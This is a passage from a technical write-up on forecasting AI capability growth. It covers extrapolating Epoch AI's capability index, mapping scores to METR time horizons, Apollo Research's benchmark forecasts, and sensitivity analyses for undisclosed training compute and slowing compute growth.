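Ho and colleagues tested date extrapolation on an earlier version of the index. They extended the frontier trend as of September 2024, and the forecast slightly underestimated the scores of the next year's models. They deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, since every model that set a new record afterwards was a reasoning model.

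### Did the Bayesian revision change the trend?

Epoch AI fitted these lines to data from September 1, 2026, before it switched the ECI to the Bayesian method that Barry describes. Comparing Fable 5.2's score with the line therefore mixes two versions of the index.

The difference is probably too small to matter. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, and that no frontier model's score changed notably. The reasoning line covers 1.7 years, so if its first and last scores had each moved by a point in opposite directions, the rate would have changed by roughly one point a year, leaving it between 13 and 15. A one-point shift also can't explain Fable 5.2's six-point lead over the trend.

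The new method is weaker at the top of the scale because it models scores with a beta distribution, which can't handle a result of exactly 100%. Such results have to be lowered slightly first, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on how this is done. The strongest models are the most likely to get perfect scores, and they also determine the end of a frontier trend.

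### Which curve to extend

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well the curve predicted later models, then added one more observation and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the three measures where progress sped up in 2024: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A single line did best on the fourth measure, which is built from WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The other three measures give more weight to programming and mathematics, where computers can check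 answers and developers have concentrated their training.

Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. A six-month test can hardly distinguish them. If one forecaster expects a constant 14 points a year and another expects a rate that starts at 14 and rises steadily by 2 points a year each year, their forecasts differ by nine points after three years but only a quarter of a point after six months, which is far less than the usual scatter between models.

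The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because its break is at the arrival of reasoning models and nobody could have drawn the second line before then. It is good evidence that a break happened, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the next one will come.

### Detecting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an acceleration in AI progress could be detected from an index. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster, generated noisy scores for them on benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty, and fitted the index to those scores. They then fitted two connected lines to the frontier models' index scores, estimating the breakpoint from the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

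With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long, whereas a fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

False alarms are the bigger problem. In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method catches every real case, an alarm would be correct less than a quarter of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

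On the historical data, the method found the April 2024 break described earlier, but the slope rose only 1.95-fold, just short of the test's twofold threshold. The test would therefore not have flagged what Epoch AI now considers a clear acceleration.

### From the index to harder tasks

The second step, using general capability to predict performance on specific tasks, comes from the "observational scaling laws" that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. According to Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which builds on that work, a single principal component accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores and predicts performance on a wide variety of tasks. An analyst can estimate the relationship from existing models' scores without training new models or knowing how the existing ones were trained.

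Epoch AI's ECI page similarly charts the expected score on each benchmark at any given ECI. Unlike time horizons, however, benchmark scores saturate at a ceiling.

To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models are more reliable on shorter tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts o1's 50% horizon at 39 minutes.

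Ho and colleagues fitted a map from their index to the horizon, using about 60% of the models for which they had both:

$$H = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Here $H$ is the 50% time horizon in minutes and $C$ is the score on their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65. The R² of 0.85 given earlier comes from the remaining models. For o1, which scores 2.28, the formula gives 46 minutes.

Most single benchmarks predict the horizon less well. GPQA Diamond, the science test, had an R² of 0.75, and the median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that was based on only about ten models.

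An R² of 0.85 may overstate how useful the index is for comparing models of the same age. Scores and horizons both rose over the period, so any two measures of progress would be correlated. The formula also gives a finite horizon for every finite score, whereas METR's paper notes that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point rise faster than the formula predicts.

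The index may also be a poor guide to practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Forecasting automation requires a fitted relationship between index scores and performance on tasks of this kind, but few models have been tested on them.

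### How error builds up along the chain

Ho and colleagues used both steps to make a forecast for October 2028. They extended the trend by three years to get an index score of about 4.4, which they converted to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, although the uncertainty in the underlying trend looks modest. The frontier was rising by 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Over three years, those rates produce scores 0.66 units apart, which the map converts to a factor of $e^{3.69 \times 0.66} \approx 11$. Uncertainty in the trend alone can therefore account for almost the whole width of the interval, which suggests that the interval leaves out error in the map.

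For small errors, the variance of the forecast on the log scale is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\ln H) \approx \beta^2\,\text{Var}(C) + (C - \bar C)^2\,\text{Var}(\beta) + \sigma^2$$

where $\beta$ is the slope of the map, $\bar C$ is the average score of the models used to fit it, and $\sigma$ is the scatter of individual models around it. The first row of the next table uses Ho and colleagues' trend. The other two use invented but fairly mild errors, for a forecast two units above the average model in the sample.

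| Source of error | Standard deviation of $\ln H$ | Typical error in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of the index, over three years | 0.62 | factor of 1.9 |
| Slope of the map, if uncertain by 10% | 0.74 | factor of 2.1 |
| Scatter around the map | 0.50 | factor of 1.6 |
| All three combined | 1.09 | factor of 3.0 |

A 95% interval would then extend a factor of about 8 in each direction, compared with about 3.4 for the trend alone. The uncertainty in the middle row grows with distance from the models used to fit the map, so it matters most in long-range forecasts.

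The published forecast is also hard to reproduce. With a score of 4.4, the rounded formula gives 48 weeks of 40 working hours, or 11 weeks of 168 hours. Rounding or a slightly different starting point may explain the difference from the published forecast, since an error of 0.3 units changes the result by a factor of three.

Extrapolating the time horizon directly against dates removes the map and its errors, but the forecast then depends heavily on the growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* starts from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the date would be one doubling later, about seven months. If the doubling time is four months, the date is about two years earlier.

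The same uncertainty is harder to see in benchmark scores close to their maximum. On ARC-AGI, using the slope given earlier, an ECI forecast five points too low reduces an expected score of 74% to 50%, but reduces one of 98% by only three percentage points. A forecast of 95% on an easy test can therefore look accurate even if the index forecast behind it was poor.

### Apollo Research's forecasts

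In February 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, used a chain of this kind to forecast AI agents' scores on three benchmarks. Agents are models connected to software that lets them use tools and work through many steps. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert.

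The researchers compared six methods. Two predicted benchmark scores directly from either pretraining compute or release date. The other four used one of those variables to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict benchmark scores. The general score was either the principal component from Ruan and colleagues' work or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model's Elo rating rises when it beats highly rated opponents.

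After testing the methods on 38 earlier models, Apollo Research chose to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. This method had done well in the tests, and release dates and Elo ratings are public for most frontier models. Using Elo also makes better use of scarce data, because far more models have an Elo rating than an agent benchmark score. For SWE-bench Verified, Apollo Research had tested only 17 models with its own simple agent.

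| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple agent | Forecast for January 2026, optimised agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – |

The best published result on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was about 81%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. With the minimal agent that the benchmark's maintainers run on every model, Opus 4.5 scored about 74%. The forecast for optimised agents was 6 percentage points too high, and the forecast for simple agents was 20 points too low.

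Some of the researchers had expected the forecasts to be too low, because almost all the data came from models that did not reason before answering. They were right about the forecast for simple agents. Developers spent 2025 training models to use tools and work in many steps, so the models probably needed less help from elaborate software. The forecast would have missed this even if the trend in general capability was accurate, because the relationship between capability and the benchmark changed. The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts are harder to check because developers have tended to run only some of the tasks or to allow several attempts.

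Apollo Research also estimated when scores would reach certain levels, and its wide intervals show how imprecise forecasts from a small sample can be. Its central estimate for when optimised agents would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Its central estimate for a score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

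### When compute growth slows

A forecaster who extrapolates a date trend assumes that compute, money and researchers will keep growing at their past rates. If compute growth slows, the forecaster has to add compute back to the model.

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

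$$\text{growth of horizon} = \varepsilon \times (\text{growth of training compute} + \text{growth of efficiency})$$

All growth rates are logarithmic, and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also take compute. Because new ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires ever more experiments, and in the long run

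$$\text{growth of efficiency} = \rho \times \text{growth of experimental compute}$$

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows at $\varepsilon(1+\rho)$ times that rate. Halving compute growth then halves the horizon's growth, and if compute stops growing, the horizon eventually stops growing too.

To use this result, a forecaster needs only the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues calculated it for OpenAI, estimating the company's total research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data. They then applied the ratio to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. Under those projections, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

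A slowdown delays distant milestones more because a larger part of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth falls to 40% of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes two and a half years, and one that was three years away takes seven and a half. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so when the slowdown begins it has further to go to reach a given length, and its delay is longer.

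These dates are based on the trend from 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled about every seven months. The speed-up Epoch AI found in late 2024 could bring the milestones forward, whether or not there is a slowdown. The estimated delays are also sensitive to the model's assumptions.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether $\varepsilon$ is constant by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using 30 data points that span about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for the balance between parameters and data. But the gains levelled off slightly at the highest compute levels. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

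The assumption that compute limits algorithmic progress is more contentious. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do much of the research could change the result far more, and Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that such systems cause runaway progress without more compute. In its paper on time horizons, METR expects compute limits to slow progress only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. It also expects AI to speed progress up by automating a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

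Recent history doesn't settle whether progress is proportional to compute growth. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. On a log scale, the growth rate has about halved, yet ECI scores rose faster over the same period. This would be evidence against proportionality if the leading developers' compute growth also slowed, but they may have avoided the slowdown by taking a larger share of the supply.

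This forecast requires the growth rate of a company's total research compute, which outsiders can estimate from spending. It does not require the compute figures for individual models that developers withhold. Even a large error in converting dollars to FLOP leaves the growth rate unchanged if the estimate is off by the same factor every year. However, if algorithms improve independently of compute, the forecaster also needs to know how much of past progress came from compute, which requires the compute slope.

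## Testing whether the unknown compute changes the forecast

A forecaster who can't find out how much compute the leading models used can still find out whether it matters. In a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster repeats the forecast under different assumptions about the unknown figures and sees which conclusions change:

1. State the target, including the period and any condition. "How fast will the best score rise if compute growth slows?" is a different question from "How much of the past rise came from compute?"
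2. List the unknown inputs, with a range for each and the evidence behind it.
3. Refit the curve with values from across those ranges.
4. Report the conclusions that hold in every fit. For the others, say which input they depend on.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a capability index has risen by $T = 14$ points a year. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, the future yearly gain is

$$T + k\,(h_{\text{future}} - h_{\text{past}})$$

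where $k$ is the compute slope and $h$ is the yearly growth of compute in powers of ten. The slope is somewhere between 10 and 15.7 points per tenfold increase, the range from the earlier three-model example. Compute has grown either 4.5-fold a year or, in the second pair of rows, only twofold.

| Past compute growth | Slope | Points a year from compute | Forecast if growth continues | Forecast if its logarithmic rate halves | Forecast if compute grows 2-fold a year from now on |
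|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 10 | 6.5 | 14 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| 4.5-fold | 15.7 | 10.3 | 14 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 2-fold | 10 | 3.0 | 14 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 2-fold | 15.7 | 4.7 | 14 | 11.6 | 14 |

If compute growth doesn't change, the forecast is 14 points under every combination. If the logarithmic rate of compute growth halves, the index slows under every combination, by 1.5 to 5.1 points a year. The results don't support the claim that compute produced most of the past gain, because compute's share ranges from 22% to 73%.

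The last column shows why a forecaster needs to know the past growth rate even when the future one is certain. Twofold growth a year would be a sharp slowdown if compute had been growing 4.5-fold, but would continue the trend if compute had been doubling. Both past rates are plausible. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, but Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Going from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁶ by mid-2026 would take growth of only 1.6-fold a year.

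The growth rate also depends on which compute the forecaster counts. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the growth of pretraining compute at four- to fivefold a year, while the compute used to train models to reason grew far faster. If reasoning training rises from 5% to 100% of pretraining compute in a year, and pretraining compute grows 4.5-fold, the total grows 8.6-fold. A slope measured on pretraining compute shouldn't be multiplied by the growth in total compute.

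### When one error affects both the slope and the growth rate

The table treats the slope and past growth as separate unknowns, which is reasonable if the slope comes from an open model family and the growth rate from closed frontier models. If both are estimated from the same frontier figures, changing one figure changes both estimates.

In the three-model example, the newest model used between $10^{25.5}$ and $10^{26.5}$ FLOP. Suppose we calculated the 4.5-fold growth rate over three years, using the middle of that range.

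| Newest model's compute | Past growth | Slope | Points a year from compute | Forecast if the logarithmic rate halves | Forecast if compute grows 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25.5}$ | 3.1-fold | 15.7 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| $10^{26}$ | 4.5-fold | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| $10^{26.5}$ | 6.6-fold | 10.0 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |

A lower compute figure for the model makes the fitted line steeper but also lowers the calculated rate of past compute growth, and the two changes nearly cancel. The forecast that assumes half the past growth rate therefore barely changes across a tenfold range of compute figures. In the last column the changes don't cancel, because the future growth rate comes from outside the data (from chip sales, say), so an error in the compute figure doesn't affect it.

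The whole curve is refitted because no single value of the missing figure produces both the highest slope and the highest growth rate. Combining the two would give 12.9 points a year from compute.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to vary one input at a time from its lowest to its highest plausible value. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) did this for a forecast of how many notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Hardware efficiency and the length of training runs hardly affected the forecast, because their plausible ranges spanned only a factor of 3 to 10. The number of models close to the largest run had a large effect at first but little by 2030, when the frontier would be far above the threshold. Which inputs matter most can therefore change with the forecast date.

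The baseline for the worked forecast uses a slope of 12.5, past growth of 4.5-fold and a halved logarithmic rate, which together give 9.9 points a year. The inputs below are listed from least to most important.

| Input changed | Range tried | Forecast, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute slope | 10 to 15.7 | 8.9 to 10.7 |
| Past trend in the index | 13 to 15 | 8.9 to 10.9 |
| Past compute growth | 2-fold to 4.5-fold | 9.9 to 12.1 |
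| Algorithmic progress | slows in proportion to compute growth, or not at all | 7.0 to 9.9 |
| Future compute growth | none to 4.5-fold | 5.8 to 14 |

The slope, which so much statistical effort goes into measuring, comes last. Future compute growth matters over four times as much.

Varying one input at a time misses interactions between inputs. For instance, if past growth was only twofold, the choice of slope changes the forecast by 0.9 points instead of 1.9. The method also doesn't account for how likely each value is, so an input can rank high just because its range was set very wide out of caution.

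### Joint simulation

A joint simulation varies everything at once:

1. Draw a plausible set of true compute values for the undisclosed models.
2. Draw a set of index scores, ideally from the Bayesian version of the ECI, so that models tested on the same benchmarks share errors.
3. Refit the curve, which gives a slope and an algorithmic trend that belong together.
4. Draw a future growth rate for compute and calculate the forecast.
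5. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 90% of results.

Whitfill and colleagues ran a simulation like this to estimate algorithmic progress from time horizons. They resampled METR's data 10,000 times and drew a new compute slope each time. They estimated that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 37 times. They did not separately account for errors in Epoch AI's compute estimates, so even that interval may be too narrow.

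#### Why independent errors give too narrow a range

Errors in compute estimates often don't average out across models, because an outsider applies the same assumptions to all of a developer's models. The easiest way to simulate these errors is to draw an independent one for each model, but independent errors do average out when there are many models.

If each estimate has an error variance of $s^2$, and a share $r$ of it is common to all $n$ models, the variance of their average error is

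$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Adding more models shrinks only the second term. Suppose the 4.5-fold growth rate comes from comparing models whose figures were published to eight models that one closed developer released three years later, and that each of the eight estimates has a 90% range extending a factor of 10 in either direction, as in Epoch AI's "likely" class.

| Share of error variance in common | 90% range for past compute growth | Forecast if the logarithmic rate halves (slope 12.5) |
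|---|---|---|
| none | 3.4- to 5.9-fold | 9.2 to 10.7 |
| half | 2.5- to 8.0-fold | 8.4 to 11.5 |
| all | 2.1- to 9.7-fold | 7.8 to 12.0 |

If half the variance is shared, treating the errors as independent makes the forecast range about half as wide as it should be. The simulation should therefore draw one error for each developer and a smaller one for each model. If several developers' figures rely on the same guess about utilisation, it should also draw an error common to those developers.

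After Anthropic's statement, Vladimir Nesov cut the compute estimate for the Opus 4 series to about a quarter in the thread started by backslashN, partly because Nesov now assumes that Anthropic trained with 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov's expectation for a 2027 frontier model fell by the same factor, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the growth between the two stayed at about 20-fold. An error shared by both estimates cancels when a forecaster compares one developer's models with each other, but it remains in full when the earlier model is another developer's and has a published compute figure.

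#### Two ways to get the simulation wrong

The simulation should draw plausible true values from the Bayesian model or from multiple imputation, both of which take the score and release date into account. If it instead adds random noise to recorded estimates that already contain classical error, the noise flattens the fitted line further, as in the first stage of SIMEX, and the results centre on the wrong answer.

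Drawing the slope and the algorithmic trend separately causes the opposite problem. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a slope of 10 goes with 7.5 points a year from algorithms, and a slope of 15.7 goes with 3.7. Separate draws can pair the two low values or the two high ones, which gives totals from 10.3 to 17.7 points a year, although the total in the index data is 14.

### Tipping points

When nobody can defend a particular range for the compute figures, the forecaster can calculate how wrong the figures would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Readers can then judge whether an error that large is likely.

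Take the claim that compute produced more than half of the past gain. It is true when $kh$ exceeds $T/2$. If growth was measured over $Y$ years and the slope comes from an open family, the claim fails once the latest compute figures are too high by a factor of

$$10^{\,Y\left(h - \frac{T}{2k}\right)}$$

With a slope of 15.7 and three years of data, that factor is 4.2. Nesov revised the estimate for one series of models by about that much after a single statement from the developer, so the claim is fragile. With a slope of 10, the claim is already false, but it would become true if the latest figures were too low by a factor of only 1.4.

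A forecast can withstand larger errors in the compute estimates than an attribution based on the same data. Suppose the forecast is that the index will rise by at least 8 points a year if the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves. The latest compute estimates would have to be too low by a factor of 2.2 to overturn this forecast with the steeper slope, and by a factor of 44 with the gentler one. The one developer to comment has said that outsiders' estimates are typically too high, and errors in that direction would not overturn the forecast.

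METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this lowers AI's share to below 50%. In the model used, progress is proportional to labour$^{0.55}$ × compute$^{0.45}$, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the resulting acceleration. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so a published figure could change the estimate of AI's share again.

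### Leaving models out

The forecaster should also refit the curve leaving out one model at a time, then one developer's models at a time, and then all the models whose compute was estimated by a given method. The last two checks matter because models from the same developer or estimated by the same method tend to share errors, and removing one model leaves the others in place. In the worked forecast, leaving out the newest model gives a slope of 10.

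A single model's compute estimate can dominate a result, even in a large dataset. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute of the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over their sample of 809 models. The end point is GPT-4.5, for which they used an unusually high estimate. Using the middle of Epoch AI's hardware range instead would reduce the growth to roughly 300-fold. The choice of test also affects whether compute's share of performance appears to be rising. They attribute most of the top model's performance to compute on both MMLU-Pro and a mathematics benchmark, but the share rose from 77% to 88% on the first and fell from 75% to 73% on the second.

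Leaving out a whole developer can remove a change in the trend. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, and the frontier followed whichever company was ahead. A forecaster who reads the combined frontier as having accelerated twice might expect a third acceleration, but would have less reason to expect one after plotting a separate line for each company.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal index for public models only, for Opus models only and for the largest model family at each date. dprkay's reading is that the index jumped with Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump and a steeper slope call for different forecasts. If 6 of the 42 points gained over three years came from a single jump, the underlying trend in the worked case is 12 points a year and not 14. dprkay also suspects that two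 of the unreleased models on the chart are versions of public ones, from the same pretraining runs. Such pairs add less information than two separate models would.

The newest frontier model will often be the most influential data point in the fit, but an influential model isn't necessarily a bad data point. Removing it shows how much the result depends on it, which is no reason to publish only the fit without it.

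### Trying other curves

The straight line in log compute is itself an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues tested it with a curve that contains the straight line as a special case:

$$\ln H = \text{constant} + \beta\,\frac{F^{\rho} - 1}{\rho}$$

$H$ is the time horizon and $F$ is training compute, adjusted for the balance between parameters and data. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the last term becomes $\beta \ln F$, the usual line. A negative $\rho$ means diminishing returns, which the data favoured. The better fit raised the explained variation only from 95% to 97% but added five years to the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon, so curves that fit the data almost equally well can give very different forecasts.

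Diminishing returns would lower even the "growth continues" forecast. If the slope averaged 12.5 in the past but has fallen to 8 at the frontier, compute now adds 2.9 fewer points a year, and the forecast drops from 14 to 11.1. A steady rise in the index is some evidence against diminishing returns, although faster algorithmic progress could have hidden them.

The rate of algorithmic progress could also change. If it slows in proportion to compute growth, halving the logarithmic rate of compute growth gives 7 points a year whatever the slope and past growth rate, so the forecast doesn't depend on the undisclosed figures. Whitfill and colleagues' version with human researchers would give 7.7. But IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI does more of the research into algorithms. Algorithms contribute 5.8 points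 a year in the baseline, and increasing that by half would offset about 70% of the loss from slower compute growth.

### The masking test

All these tools depend on the ranges that go into them. A masking test would check the ranges and the fitting method together, using models whose compute is public:

1. Fit the curve to open models with their published compute figures. Record the slope, the time trend and forecasts for some later open models.
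2. Hide some of the figures. The choice should imitate real secrecy, so it should fall mostly on recent, large models from one or two developers and not on models picked at random.
3. Estimate the hidden figures with the methods outsiders use for closed models, such as hardware, reported cost, price and benchmark scores.
4. Refit the curve several times: without the masked models, with single estimates, with ranges and with multiple imputation.
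5. Compare each result with the first fit. Check how often the stated intervals contain the true compute, the original slope and the later models' scores.

Epoch AI tested benchmark-based compute estimates by hiding known compute figures and comparing the estimates with them. No published study appears to have refit a scaling curve with such estimates in place of the known figures and compared the slopes and forecasts.

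Epoch AI's published numbers allow a very small version of this test. The true compute of the three Llama 3 models spans a factor of 53 from smallest to largest, and the masked estimates span a factor of 131. Dividing the same gain in capability by the wider gap gives a slope 19% too low, so a true slope of 10 becomes 8.1. In the worked forecast with 4.5-fold past growth and a halved rate, this error raises the predicted gain only slightly, from 10.7 points a year to 11.3. It would matter more for an attribution, where it lowers compute's share of the gain from 47% to 38%. Three models from one family are far too few to show the typical error.

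A proper test is difficult because estimators already know the figures for famous open models. They would have to follow a fixed written procedure, or record their estimates before a developer publishes its technical report. Open models may also be easier to estimate than closed ones. For example, their parameter counts are public, so the test would have to hide those too.

The European Commission's AI Office, which can request developers' compute figures, could run the test on closed models by comparing those figures with outside estimates. It could publish only the average error, how the error varies with model size, and how much of it is shared by models from the same developer. Forecasters need those three results for a simulation, and none would reveal any particular model's compute.

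### The future path of compute

Even if developers disclosed all their past compute, the most important input in the worked forecast, future compute growth, would still be unknown. That growth depends on money, electricity and chips, so estimating it requires separate evidence.

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity was likely to be the first constraint, limiting runs to between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, compute would have to grow 2.1- to 5.3-fold a year to reach those limits by mid-2030. With past growth of 4.5-fold and slopes from 10 to 15.7, the index would rise by 8.8 to 15.1 points a year. But Epoch AI estimated what is physically possible, and developers may choose to build less.

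Investment could vary much more. In Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of model counts, the largest training cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion if AI progress disappoints, $200 billion if trends continue and $1 trillion if investors expect widespread automation. The forecast gives 61, 235 and 528 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 in these three scenarios, which also differ in how many models developers release and how many come close to the largest run. Epoch AI kept the scenarios separate and, within each one, simulated only hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute across models. After checking how much electricity the scenarios would need, it cut the middle one from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

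Recent spending suggests that compute will keep growing rapidly. Josh You finds that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation every year, as Epoch AI assumes in its forecast, total compute is growing 5.2-fold a year at Anthropic and 3.9-fold at OpenAI. These totals probably include compute for serving customers and running experiments, so they suit a model based on total research compute, such as Whitfill and colleagues', better than a curve fitted to single training runs. Whitfill and colleagues have released a web tool that turns any path for compute into a path for time horizons.

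A simulation should let the path of future compute depend on its other variables. Rapid progress attracts investment, which pays for more compute, and disappointing progress discourages investment. Treating progress and compute as unrelated makes extreme outcomes look too rare. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar gap in its forecast, which leaves out how investment, hardware and training time affect one another.

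Separate forecasts for each path, published with their probabilities, are usually clearer than a single average. If continued growth and a halved logarithmic rate are equally likely, the baseline forecasts of 14 and 9.9 points a year average about 12, which neither path would produce. A reader who disagrees with the probabilities can't recalculate the forecast from the average alone.

### What a published forecast should report

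A reader needs the following to judge how far a forecast depends on undisclosed compute:

- the target, the edition of the capability index and the kind of compute counted
- how many of the models have published compute figures, how the forecaster estimated the rest, and what share of the error each developer's models have in common
- the compute slope, the past growth of compute and the algorithmic trend from the same fit, with the results of leaving out each developer
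- a separate forecast for each future path of compute, and whether algorithmic progress slows with it
- the tipping point for each main conclusion, as a factor by which the compute figures would have to be wrong

For the worked case, the forecaster could write: "The index will rise by about 14 points a year if compute keeps growing at its past rate. If compute's logarithmic growth rate halves, the index will rise by between 9 and 12.5 points a year, or by about 7 if algorithmic progress slows in proportion. We can't say whether compute produced most of the past gain. It did if the slope is the steepest we consider plausible, unless recent compute estimates are more than four times too high."
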